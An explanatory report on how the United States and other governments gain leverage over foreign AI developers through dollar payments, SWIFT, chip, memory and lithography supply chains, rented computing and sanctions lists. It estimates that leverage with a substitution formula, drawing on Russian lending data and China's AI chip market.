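# Financial and supply-chain leverage over foreign AI developers

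## What AI developers need from abroad and where it can be withheld

Governments sometimes try to influence an AI developer in another country by controlling what it can obtain from abroad. They may want to make it obey an export control or accept a safety condition, or simply to slow it down. Because the developer is outside the government's territory, the government usually gives its orders to the banks that move the developer's money, the companies that design and make its chips, and the owners of the data centres it rents. Most such measures so far have been American, and most have targeted China, but much of the evidence on how this pressure works comes from the measures against Russia since 2022.

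An access point is a good or service that an AI developer needs from abroad and that some government can order firms not to supply. How much leverage it gives depends on what the developer would lose by switching to its best alternative.

A developer in Asia that wants to train a large model first needs computing power. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to US export controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes frontier AI as reliant on thousands of the most advanced processors and memory chips. The developer can buy these already mounted in servers, or rent time on servers in someone else's data centre, perhaps in a third country. Either way it has to spend money long before it earns any, so it needs investors or lenders, some of whom may be foreign. It also needs a way to pay suppliers who quote their prices in dollars. To recover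 its costs it needs customers, and its home market may be too small to provide enough of them. Lacking any one of these can make the rest useless. A developer with cash and a willing seller still gets no servers if no bank will process the payment or the seller cannot get an export licence.

### One dollar payment, step by step

Suppose the developer owes $20 million to a server maker in Taiwan, and neither company's bank has an account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This is normal, because few central banks open their domestic payment systems to banks with no presence in the country (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023, *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*). Banks instead use correspondent accounts, which are accounts that one bank holds at another to make payments in a currency it cannot settle itself. The developer's bank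 has one at a large bank in New York, and the server maker's bank has one at a different New York bank.

1. The developer instructs its bank to pay, and the bank debits the developer's dollar balance.
2. The developer's bank sends two messages over SWIFT, the network that banks use to exchange payment instructions. One goes to the server maker's bank and announces the payment. The other goes to the New York correspondent and orders it to move the dollars.
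3. The New York correspondent checks the names in the message against sanctions lists. It debits the account of the developer's bank and sends $20 million to the second New York bank through CHIPS or Fedwire, the two American systems for large dollar payments.
4. The second New York bank runs its own checks and credits the account of the server maker's bank.
5. The server maker's bank credits the server maker.

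FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, part of the manual US bank examiners use, calls this a cover payment because the transfer in New York covers the obligation created by the first message. If both foreign banks use the same New York correspondent, the third step needs no payment system, because the correspondent moves the sum from one account to the other on its own books.

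Any of the four banks can stop the payment, but US law directly binds only the two in New York. If the developer is under blocking sanctions, those two must block the payment instead of just declining it. Under the US Treasury's definition, which Cipriani and colleagues reproduce, blocking means setting the funds aside and freezing them so that the owner cannot reach them until the Treasury acts. A bank can do this even to money that is only passing through. The two Asian banks answer first to their own governments. They have mostly commercial reasons to care about American rules, since they could lose their New York accounts or face secondary sanctions, which are penalties threatened against foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party.

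The developer's own bank knows its customer and may have the invoice, but the New York banks know much less. Until November 2009, the bank-to-bank message in a cover payment did not have to name the original payer or the final payee, so a New York bank could move money without learning whose it was. Swift then introduced a format with mandatory fields for both names, according to FFIEC. A newer standard, ISO 20022, has since replaced that format and keeps a distinct message for cover payments. Swift's *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* (2025) dates the final changeover to 22 November 2025.

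A US bank that sees a name on a payment message may still know little about who is paying. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, another part of the same manual, notes that US banks have no general duty to investigate the customers of the foreign banks they serve, although they must assess the foreign bank itself and watch its account for suspicious activity. The foreign bank may also let other banks use its New York account, an arrangement known as nesting, which puts another institution between the US bank and the person paying. If the developer buys through a trading company, the message carries the trading company's name. The National Interest's *Can Banks Stop Russia and China from Evading Sanctions?* points out that banks can screen the parties to a trade far more easily than they can inspect the goods. Many trade documents are still on paper, and a bank often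 handles only one part of the transaction.

Correspondent banking is also shrinking. Compliance checks cost money, and an account for a small bank in a risky country may not earn enough to cover them. According to Cipriani and colleagues, the number of active correspondent banks fell by roughly 22 percent between 2011 and 2019, while the value of cross-border payments grew. A developer can therefore lose access to dollar payments through New York even if no government has sanctioned it.

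Some dollar payments between foreigners do not pass through New York. Hong Kong has its own settlement system for US dollars, as well as systems for euros and renminbi, and two banks with access to the dollar system can settle a dollar debt there.

### Messaging and settlement

The FFIEC manual divides a funds transfer into the instructions and the actual movement of money. SWIFT carries the instructions, but it holds no accounts and does not clear or settle payments. CHIPS and Fedwire move the money. Removal from SWIFT is therefore different from losing access to dollars, although public discussion often equates the two.

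Banks founded SWIFT in 1973 as a cooperative under Belgian law to replace telex, which could require more than ten messages for a single cross-border transaction. SWIFT now connects over 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories. It says that it does not monitor or control the messages its users send, and that banks and their authorities decide whether a payment is lawful. It also says that it cannot choose among national sanctions regimes and must follow EU law, which has several times required it to disconnect banks.

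The Federal Reserve Banks run Fedwire, which moves each payment individually from one bank's account at the central bank to another's. The Federal Reserve (2025) describes settlement as immediate, final and irrevocable. CHIPS, which is owned by a group of banks, continuously offsets what its members owe one another, so a dollar of funding supports about $26 of payments. It handles more than $2 trillion a day and has 43 direct participants, according to its operator (The Clearing House, *CHIPS*). Everyone else reaches CHIPS through one of those banks. A foreign bank may join either system through a branch in the United States, but the branch is then subject to US regulation, so the bank cannot avoid American law by joining.

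A bank that loses SWIFT still has its New York account, and its correspondent may still lawfully act on instructions sent another way. FFIEC lists e-mail, fax, telephone and telex among the possibilities. These are slow and awkward at scale, and Cipriani and colleagues are right to call exclusion from SWIFT particularly costly, since there are very few alternatives. A bank that loses its correspondent accounts can still send SWIFT messages and use them to pay in euros or renminbi, but no one in New York will move dollars for it. The European Union has the decisive legal authority over messaging and the United States over dollar settlement, so the United States can cut off a bank's dollars without the EU's help.

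### One server, from design to data centre

The server that the $20 million pays for takes more steps to make than to pay for. An American company such as Nvidia or AMD designs its AI chips with specialised software. CSIS names the leading suppliers of this software as Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which it lists as German and American.

The designer sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other firms design. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Foundries depend on machines that very few companies can build. ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography equipment that prints circuit patterns on silicon, Tokyo Electron in Japan supplies other tools, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make process and inspection equipment. Some of these machines contain critical parts from another country. CSIS cites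 the lithography light sources made by Cymer, an American firm.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked close to the processor to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. CSIS puts the 2023 market shares at 53 percent for SK Hynix and 38 percent for Samsung, both South Korean companies, and 9 percent for Micron, an American one.

After this stage, more companies are involved. An assembler mounts the chips in servers with power supplies and networking parts. A distributor or reseller may take the order and arrange shipping, and a freight forwarder may hold the goods on the way. The server then goes into a data centre, whose owner may use it or rent it out by the hour. Any company in this chain can refuse to pass the goods on, and a government with authority over that company can order it to refuse. The companies differ in how much they know about the end user.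 The foundry knows which designer placed the order but has little reason to know who will end up with the chips. The distributor knows the name on its invoice. Only the data centre's operator can know who is using the machines, and even it may know only the name on an account.

Large dollar payments are easier for a government to police than technology, because they pass through a few dozen banks that keep searchable records, employ large compliance staffs and have much to lose. *The National Interest* observes that technology has no equivalent, and that manufacturers admit they can hardly police where their products go after a sale. A government can still stop supply upstream with a few orders, because only a handful of firms make the chips, memory and machines. Downstream, buyers can resell the goods, and each resale adds a party the manufacturer has never dealt with. Rules written around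 shipments are also poorly suited to developers that rent computing, since those developers never take delivery of a chip.

### The Entity List and the SDN List

Two American lists correspond roughly to these two paths. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, keeps the Entity List. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List).

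The Entity List governs goods. Once BIS has listed a company, anyone sending it an item subject to US export rules needs a licence, and BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee (such as a forwarding agent), the final recipient or the end-user. It covers re-exports from third countries and transfers inside a country as well as shipments from the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or tools. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025), some entries apply to every item under US export rules and others only to some of them, so one listed developer may be unable to buy an ordinary laptop while another faces a narrower ban.

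The list does not freeze money, so a developer on it can keep a dollar account and receive payments. BIS says in *Can I purchase items from a company that is listed* that its authority extends only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers.

An SDN listing freezes whatever the developer owns within US jurisdiction and forbids US persons, including companies and banks, to deal with it. The developer loses American investors, lenders, suppliers and customers, along with its ability to make payments through New York. The listing does not stop a foreign company from selling it goods for renminbi, since no US person need take part, but an export control may. Under one section of the export rules, BIS also restricts shipments to parties that OFAC has blocked under certain sanctions programmes. But a government that wants only to keep advanced chips from a developer does not need to freeze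 the developer's assets, and doing so harms many more of its trading partners.

### Cutting off, bargaining and watching

A government can use either list to deny access or to set conditions on it. Denial is meant to limit what the target can do. It can succeed even if the developer never changes its mind, because a model that needs ten thousand chips cannot be trained on two thousand in the same time. A condition grants access in return for specified conduct, such as a promise not to resell the chips. This demands more of the government, because the developer has to believe that complying will keep the supply open, and the government has to be able to check whether the developer has complied.

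That need for information connects with the best-known theory of this kind of power, which the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs because businesses prefer the bank, exchange or messaging service that everyone else already uses. Leaving a hub is hard unless many others leave at the same time. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it as a weapon in two ways, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. It can shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or it can collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

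To use a hub as leverage, a state needs both authority over it and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman argue that in financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor the network and cut others off from it, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic without anyone's agreement, but it lacked the institutions to cut other states off.

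Using a financial network to cut someone off can interfere with using it to monitor them. A bank that closes a suspicious customer's account also stops recording what that customer does, and a developer denied access to New York's banks will make its next payment where American officials cannot trace it. Surveillance can also lead users to leave the network or reorganise it. After September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records from the network's American data centre. The dispute that followed led SWIFT to process European and North American traffic separately, and Cipriani and colleagues report that US surveillance cannot reach the European zone, which most countries have chosen to join.

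Farrell and Newman's theory, applied to AI, fits dollar payments closely. It fits chips less well, because they tested it on financial messaging and the internet and say only that anecdotes suggest something similar in supply chains. They also exclude markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity and no shared network is necessary. Advanced chips have few suppliers, so cutting off supply is plausible, but a chip maker does not automatically observe its products after the sale the way a bank observes an account. The theory fits access to customers least well, because Farrell and Newman classify refusing a developer access to a large national market as market power, which they treat as separate from control of a hub.

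An older objection comes from Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence predicted that networks would have several competing hubs and that imbalances would lessen as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that the main networks have become more centralised, but concede that they may change in the longer term. The disagreement is partly about time, since a rival supplier that may exist in ten years does not help a developer that needs servers this year.

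### Which governments hold which access points

Authority follows the location of the firm or system, with the large exception that US export rules extend to some foreign-made goods.

| Access point | Main firms or systems | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC and other foundries | Taiwan and other host countries; United States, through the foreign direct product rule |
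| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chipmaking tools | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Dollar settlement | New York correspondent banks, CHIPS, Fedwire | United States |
| Payment messaging | SWIFT | European Union |
| Rented computing | Cloud and data-centre companies | The country where the servers stand; the company's home country |
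| Investment and loans | Funds, banks, stock markets | The investor's or lender's home country |
| Customers | Businesses and public bodies | The customer's home country |

The United States can help withhold most of the items in the table, but it can withhold few of them alone. It can block dollar settlement in New York by itself. To withhold chipmaking tools, it needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, or it has to extend its own rules to their companies. In its review of the controls up to 2024, CSIS judged that their success would depend on other countries joining them. Farrell and Newman expect the same dependence wherever hubs are spread across several jurisdictions.

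They also name the European Union and, increasingly, China as powers able to use networks in this way. China decides who may sell to its very large market. In 2015 it set up a cross-border payment system for the renminbi, with its own messaging system. It has also restricted exports of critical minerals, which gives it leverage near the start of the supply chain for American-designed servers.

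## Estimating how much leverage an access point gives

A government applying pressure (the sender) can estimate its leverage over a developer by working through four questions.

1. What share of the supply do the sender and its allies control? The relevant supply is what the developer could actually buy, which may be much less than world output.
2. How good is the best substitute? Even an adequate chip is a poor substitute if its maker can supply only a few thousand.
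3. How long would switching take? A developer with a year's stockpile has a year to find another supplier before the cut-off reduces its output.
4. What would the cut-off cost the sender? Its own companies lose sales, and the target's government may retaliate. A high cost makes the threat less believable, however much the developer stands to lose.

### What a threat is worth

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) calculate leverage from the sender's share of supply and the substitutes available to the target. The target can accept the sender's demands and keep buying everything it needs, or refuse and lose the inputs that the sender controls. It will accept only if complying costs less than exclusion, so the loss from exclusion is the most that the sender can demand. They assume that the target rearranges all its purchases after a cut-off,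 so their measure describes the medium run and leaves out the disruption of the first weeks.

Suppose a buyer spreads its spending over many foreign suppliers of an input, and those with a share *s* of that spending stop selling. The cost of getting the same benefit from the remaining suppliers rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the buyer switches between suppliers. If σ is 3, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price cuts its relative sales by about 3 percent. The formula applies only when σ is greater than 1 and the share *s* is less than 1. It comes from the standard price index for a basket of similar goods, which adds up the suppliers weighted by their shares and raises the sum to the power 1/(1 − σ). Removing a share *s* leaves 1 − *s* of the sum.

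The cost rises slowly at first and then very steeply. With σ at 3, losing half the supply multiplies the cost by 1.4, losing 90 percent by 3.2, and losing 99 percent by 10. The last ally to join a cut-off can therefore add more pressure than the first. Clayton and colleagues make this point about Singapore, a financial centre outside their American coalition, which includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

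Because the relationship is so steep, the sender also loses power quickly when a rival appears. Clayton and colleagues argue that a fall in the coalition's share of finance from 90 to 80 percent would remove a great deal of its power, contrary to American officials' frequent claim that small alternatives do not threaten the dollar. With Clayton and colleagues' elasticity for financial services, 1.78, the factor drops from about 19 to about 8. If another provider had a tenth of the market, a small or medium-sized economy could withstand much of the coalition's pressure without becoming equally dependent on that provider.

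### Dollar lending to Russia, 2013 to 2021

Russia is an example of a controlled share falling. After the invasion of Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union barred their banks from providing new financing to some large Russian firms, but most other Russian firms could still borrow abroad until 2022. In *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit*, Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry (2025) studied what lenders did during that period. They combined Bank for International Settlements figures on cross-border claims (what borrowers in one country owe to banks in others) with confidential records from every bank resident in the United Kingdom. They also used data on Russian firms' balance sheets and on syndicated loans, which several banks make together.

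Although the sanctions on Russia treated dollars and euros alike, the dollar share of claims on the country fell from about 65 to 25 percent between 2014 and 2021, while the euro share rose from about 20 to 45 percent. Unsanctioned firms accounted for all of the growth in euro borrowing, so sanctions evasion does not explain it.

Garofalo and colleagues attribute the change to settlement risk. A correspondent bank in New York is strictly liable for breaches of US sanctions and may refuse a dollar repayment if it cannot verify the people behind it. This gave lenders in any country a reason to prefer euros. In the British records, banks from sanctioning countries reduced their claims on Russia by 20 to 40 percent relative to other banks, but banks of every nationality increased their euro claims relative to their dollar claims about fourfold. Banks that lent in both currencies charged roughly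 half a percentage point more for dollar loans.

Garofalo and colleagues accept that pressure from the Russian government may also have helped move borrowers out of dollars. But their explanation fits better with the fact that banks from sanctioning countries that had lent to Russia before 2014 made similar changes in other emerging markets, where the Russian government had no say.

One measure of American control is the share of cross-border claims on Russian borrowers that were owed to American banks, owed to banks from allied countries, or owed in dollars to banks from elsewhere. That share fell from 97 percent in 2013 to 74 percent at the end of 2021. It would have fallen further if allied banks had not increased their lending in currencies other than the dollar, mainly euros. The United States can use that lending as leverage only while its allies cooperate, because a euro loan from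 a French bank to a Russian borrower doesn't have to pass through a bank in New York.

A sender that withdrew 97 percent of the supply would leave 3 percent. If σ is 3, that gives 1 divided by the square root of 0.03, or about 5.8. Withdrawing 74 percent would leave 26 percent and give about 2.0. The extra cost the sender could threaten thus fell by four-fifths while its share fell by less than a quarter.

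The value of σ is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| σ | Cost factor at 97% | Cost factor at 74% | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 90 | 5.6 | Clayton and colleagues, for financial services |
| 3 | 5.8 | 2.0 | Garofalo and colleagues, lenders switching between dollars and euros |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | Clayton and colleagues, for goods and other services |
| 13 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Garofalo and colleagues, a different specification |

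The Russian loan data only weakly support an elasticity of 3. After 2014, the price of euro loans relative to dollar loans fell by 23 percent and their relative volume rose by about 75 percent, which implies an elasticity of roughly 3. But this measures how easily lenders changed currency, and is little evidence of how borrowers would have coped if dollars and allied euros had both disappeared. The size of the factor is therefore very uncertain. The decline is more robust, because the extra cost falls by roughly two-thirds or more in every row.

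Small errors in the share also matter when it is close to 100 percent. Classifying banks by location instead of nationality lowers Garofalo and colleagues' estimate of the controlled share by 4 to 8 percentage points. With σ at 3, a share of 90 percent instead of 97 would reduce the factor from 5.8 to 3.2. The factor also depends on which countries take part. If the United States had acted alone and reached only the dollar claims, the share would have been about 65 percent before the sanctions and 25 percent in 2021, giving factors of about 1.7 and 1.2.

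### From the foreign supply to the whole loss

The factor applies only to what the target buys abroad, so its overall loss is smaller if it can turn to domestic suppliers. Clayton and colleagues assume that domestic goods replace foreign ones less easily than foreign goods replace each other, and they set the elasticity of substitution between domestic and foreign goods at half of σ. Using their method with σ at 3 and a controlled share of 97 percent, the total cost of an input would rise by about 28 percent for a country that buys a fifth of it abroad, and to about 3.5 times its original level for a country that buys four-fifths abroad. If the input made up 5 percent of spending, their formula would put the loss at about 5 percent of profits in the first country and 22 percent in the second.

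This explains why, in their 2019 data, the American coalition had less power over China than over any other country they plot, even though it supplied more than 80 or 90 percent of imported financial services in many countries. China is large enough to produce much of what it needs.

But an AI developer buys a few unusual products, and a national average may hide its dependence on them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia held about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI computing before the export controls. With σ at 3, losing Nvidia would multiply the cost by about 3.2. That estimate is probably too low for a large developer, because the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet any demand at their old prices.

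Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot do that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output would supply as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. A developer that offers Huawei a higher price may get chips sooner, but mostly by taking them from another Chinese buyer.

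A substitute's quality also depends on the task. Assuming a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more when a finished model is answering users. Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. A single elasticity for AI chips would average over training models and running them.

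### Ranking the access points for a Chinese developer

The controls on components affect a developer indirectly, by limiting how many chips Huawei and its Chinese competitors can make. High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei's weaker processors would then become the main constraint, so its output from Chinese memory alone could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provided that year, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

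Foundry capacity is less of a constraint than the number of chips suggests. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline, Huawei's AI processors needed at most 20,000. Quality is the larger problem, because SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030.

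SMIC cannot easily catch up without extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits. Only ASML has managed to build the machines. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, cites an optimistic estimate that a Chinese prototype could produce working chips by 2030, but judges that replacing ASML's machines would probably take more than a decade. Lithography therefore gives the most durable leverage, but also the slowest to take effect, because a foundry that received its first machine tomorrow would not deliver more chips to a developer this year.

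Cutting off rented computing works much faster than banning chip sales, because a chip already installed in China keeps running when sales stop, while access to a rented one can end with the contract. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the United States' share of the world's deployed computing power at more than 70 percent in September 2025. After Chinese companies lost the right to buy American-designed chips, they could still rent them in third countries, which weakened the ban on sales. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in South-East Asia grew to serve them. A US rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for remote access above a set limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives that limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to roughly 760 H100s. Existing providers have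 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Developers vary more in how much they need dollars. A developer that buys Huawei chips, borrows in China and sells to Chinese customers needs few dollars, while one that orders servers from Taiwan may need them for every purchase unless the seller accepts euros or renminbi. Russian borrowers as a group took about seven years to move away from the dollar, though a borrower negotiating a new loan could choose another currency immediately.

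Foreign capital probably gives the least leverage over the largest companies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Buyers that large can pay for computing with revenue from their Chinese businesses. A start-up with little revenue is more vulnerable to losing a foreign investor.

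| Rank | Access point | Share controlled by the United States and allies | Best substitute | Switching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI chips | Nvidia makes about 96% of its and Huawei's combined computing power (2026) | Huawei's Ascend chips | Huawei stays 3–4 years behind until at least 2030 |
| 2 | High-bandwidth memory | Nvidia has 73 times Huawei's domestic supply (2026) | Chinese memory; slower types of memory | Gap still elevenfold in 2028 |
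| 3 | Rented computing | More than 70% of deployed computing is in the United States (2025) | Chinese data centres | Up to 90 days to lose access; years to replace it with equal chips |
| 4 | Foundry service | TSMC alone makes the most advanced AI chips | SMIC, at half the density | After 2030 |
| 5 | Lithography | ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet machines | Older machines, at higher cost | Probably more than a decade |
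| 6 | Dollar payments | Above 80–90% of imported finance in many countries (2019); China's own figure is uncertain | Euros, renminbi, Chinese banks | Immediate for some contracts; years for a whole market |
| 7 | Foreign capital | Uncertain | Chinese lenders, investors and company revenue | Short for large groups, longer for start-ups |

This order is a judgement about the years to 2028. Over ten years, lithography would move to the top because it limits every later generation of Chinese chips. The entries also depend on one another. A developer can replace purchased chips with rented ones, so the sender has to restrict both to get the full leverage of either. Withholding memory makes Nvidia's chips harder to do without, because it keeps Huawei's scarce. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a sender gains power either by making its own supply more attractive or by making the target's alternatives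 worse.

The United States has already used much of this leverage. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, so Washington can no longer threaten to cut off those sales. It can offer to restore them in return for some commitment, but that offer is worth less if Beijing does not want the chips. *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described shipments of Nvidia's H200 as stalled by regulatory uncertainty while the Chinese government promoted domestic hardware. Chinese demand for computing remains strong, however, and TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between demand and supply is still widening.

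### Single chokepoints and the overall balance

A sender may also have power over the wrong company. The United States could seriously harm a Chinese foundry by withholding tools, but the foundry cannot make a model developer accept a safety condition. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) analyses this mismatch. Pressing firms separately has one advantage for the sender, which is that each firm that abandons a rival technology makes it less useful to the others, and no single firm takes this into account. A government does take it into account and so resists more, but it can order one industry to change in order to protect another. However, the paper models a small country, and pressing Beijing brings the rest of a very large economy into the dispute.

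Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks that wider balance matters more than any single access point. Kilcrease compared 20 cases of American economic pressure and concluded that genuine chokepoints, where the United States fully controls the activity it wants to deny, are rare. Even a genuine chokepoint may not be enough, because the target can retaliate elsewhere. China can respond to restrictions on advanced chips by withholding rare earths, and Russia could respond to financial sanctions by exploiting Europe's dependence on its energy. For this reason, American officials left energy payments out of the early sanctions on Russia, which made the sanctions weaker.

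Chokepoints look rather more effective under Kilcrease's own classification. The United States and its partners controlled a chokepoint in four of the 20 cases. Two of those succeeded, one had mixed results and one failed. They had partial influence in 13 cases, three of which succeeded, and no chokepoint in the other three, all of which failed. The sample is small, and one analyst chose and graded the cases, but the results suggest that a chokepoint improves the odds of success without guaranteeing it.

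The controls on AI chips are one of the two successes with a full chokepoint. They fit poorly with the argument about overall balance, because few targets of American pressure have had as much economic leverage of their own as China. The controls succeeded partly because they were meant to deny China the chips, so its ability to hold out in a negotiation mattered less. China's leverage did matter when the United States tried to go further. In 2025 the United States paused a plan to extend the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms, after China responded with controls on rare earths.

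The formula counts only what the target loses, but a sender also has to estimate its own losses, which differ greatly from one kind of chip to another. Kilcrease cites an industry estimate that China provides nearly a third of the semiconductor sector's revenue. American companies have already lost most of their Chinese sales of the most advanced AI chips, and demand elsewhere has kept their research spending strong. A wider cut-off would threaten the income they still earn from older chips. It would also give China a reason to withhold mainstream chips, packaging and final assembly, all of which it dominates.

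## Cutting off dollar payments

A government can cut a developer off from dollars by freezing its assets or pressuring its banks. The United States has five main instruments for this. Only the harshest, full blocking, can apply to a company that trains AI models. The others apply to banks and other financial institutions, so they affect a developer when its bank loses access to dollar clearing in New York or drops the developer to keep that access.

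| Instrument, from mildest to harshest | Legal basis | Finding required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | None needed | None | Treasury officials |
| Conditions on correspondent accounts | A sanctions order such as Executive Order 14114 (Russia) or 13902 (Iran) | The bank handled a significant transaction of a kind the order describes; under the Iran order, it did so knowingly | Treasury |
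| Closure of correspondent accounts | The same orders, or section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act | As above, or the bank is "of primary money laundering concern" | Treasury; FinCEN under section 311 |
| Ban on transfers | Section 9714 of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act, or a similar law on opioids | The institution is of primary money laundering concern in connection with Russian illicit finance or opioid trafficking | FinCEN |
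| Full blocking | An executive order, or a statute on a particular kind of misconduct | The target meets the criteria in the order or statute | OFAC or the State Department |

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury bureau that administers anti-money-laundering rules. The executive orders are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreigners' property and transactions after declaring a national emergency.

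### From a private warning to a freeze

In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the Treasury wrote to banks in China, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Oman that it had evidence of illicit Iranian money passing through them. Fox Business' *Trump admin's Operation Epic Fury takes aim at banks handling Iranian money* quotes a senior official who called the letters a first step towards secondary sanctions. According to Business Standard's *Will impose secondary sanctions if Iranian funds flow through China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two Chinese banks had received letters but refused to name them. Withholding the names lets a bank drop the business, or the Treasury drop the matter, without appearing to back down. TRT World's *China decries US sanctions threat on its banks over Iran* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry still objected publicly and called any such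 sanctions illegal without UN Security Council approval.

Conditions let a bank keep its New York account but limit what it can use the account for. For example, the Treasury might allow personal remittances but forbid trade finance. Only some orders require the Treasury to show that the bank knew what it was doing. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that the Iran order covers only banks that knowingly facilitate a significant transaction. In November 2026, OFAC added a warning about that order to more than 1,000 existing entries on the SDN List. A bank's screening software may now show the warning whenever a payment matches one of those names, though the change put nobody new under sanctions.

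The Treasury can also order American banks to close a foreign financial institution's account. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) barred American banks from holding correspondent accounts for Huione, a Cambodian financial group. They must also apply special checks to other foreign banks' accounts, because Huione could otherwise keep paying in dollars through those banks.

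A ban on transfers is broader, since it covers money sent to or from the institution by any route. On 6 November 2026 FinCEN ordered such a ban against MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange incorporated in the Seychelles. According to Steptoe, FinCEN alleges that at least $16.7 billion of MEXC's transactions over five years had links to cybercrime, sanctions evasion or other illegal business, including some transactions with sanctioned Russian exchanges. The order has not yet taken effect. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026) reports that on 4 December FinCEN postponed it by 30 days and changed nothing else.

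To impose a transfer ban, FinCEN needs only reasonable grounds for its conclusion, according to Morgan Lewis' *FinCEN Issues First Transaction Ban on Certain Mexico-Based Financial Institutions* (2025), which describes three orders under the opioid law. An American bank must reject a forbidden transfer, but McDermott's *FinCEN bars transfers with three Mexico financial firms* notes that the bank does not have to freeze the money.

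Full blocking freezes the target's assets, and the target need not be a bank. OFAC blocked Shanghai Heiying, a Chinese cybersecurity company, at the same time as its founder and majority owner, Zhou Shuai. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, it blocked the company because Zhou owned or controlled it or because it had acted for him. Blocking also creates risks for foreign companies, because the Treasury forbids them to cause an American to violate sanctions, even if the American does so unwittingly. A Taiwanese server maker that asked a blocked developer to pay in dollars could therefore break this rule if a New York bank handled the payment.

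### The 50 percent rule

Under the Treasury's 50 percent rule, blocking extends automatically to any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. Two unrelated blocked investors with stakes of 30 and 20 percent are enough to block a company. Without the rule, a blocked company could continue doing business through an unlisted subsidiary.

The rule applies to indirect ownership one step at a time. Suppose a blocked founder owns half of a holding company, which owns half of an AI laboratory. The rule covers the holding company, so its full stake in the laboratory counts and the rule covers the laboratory too, although the founder's economic interest in it is only 25 percent. If the founder owned 49 percent of the holding company, none of that company's stake would count, and the rule would not cover the laboratory even if the holding company owned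 all of it.

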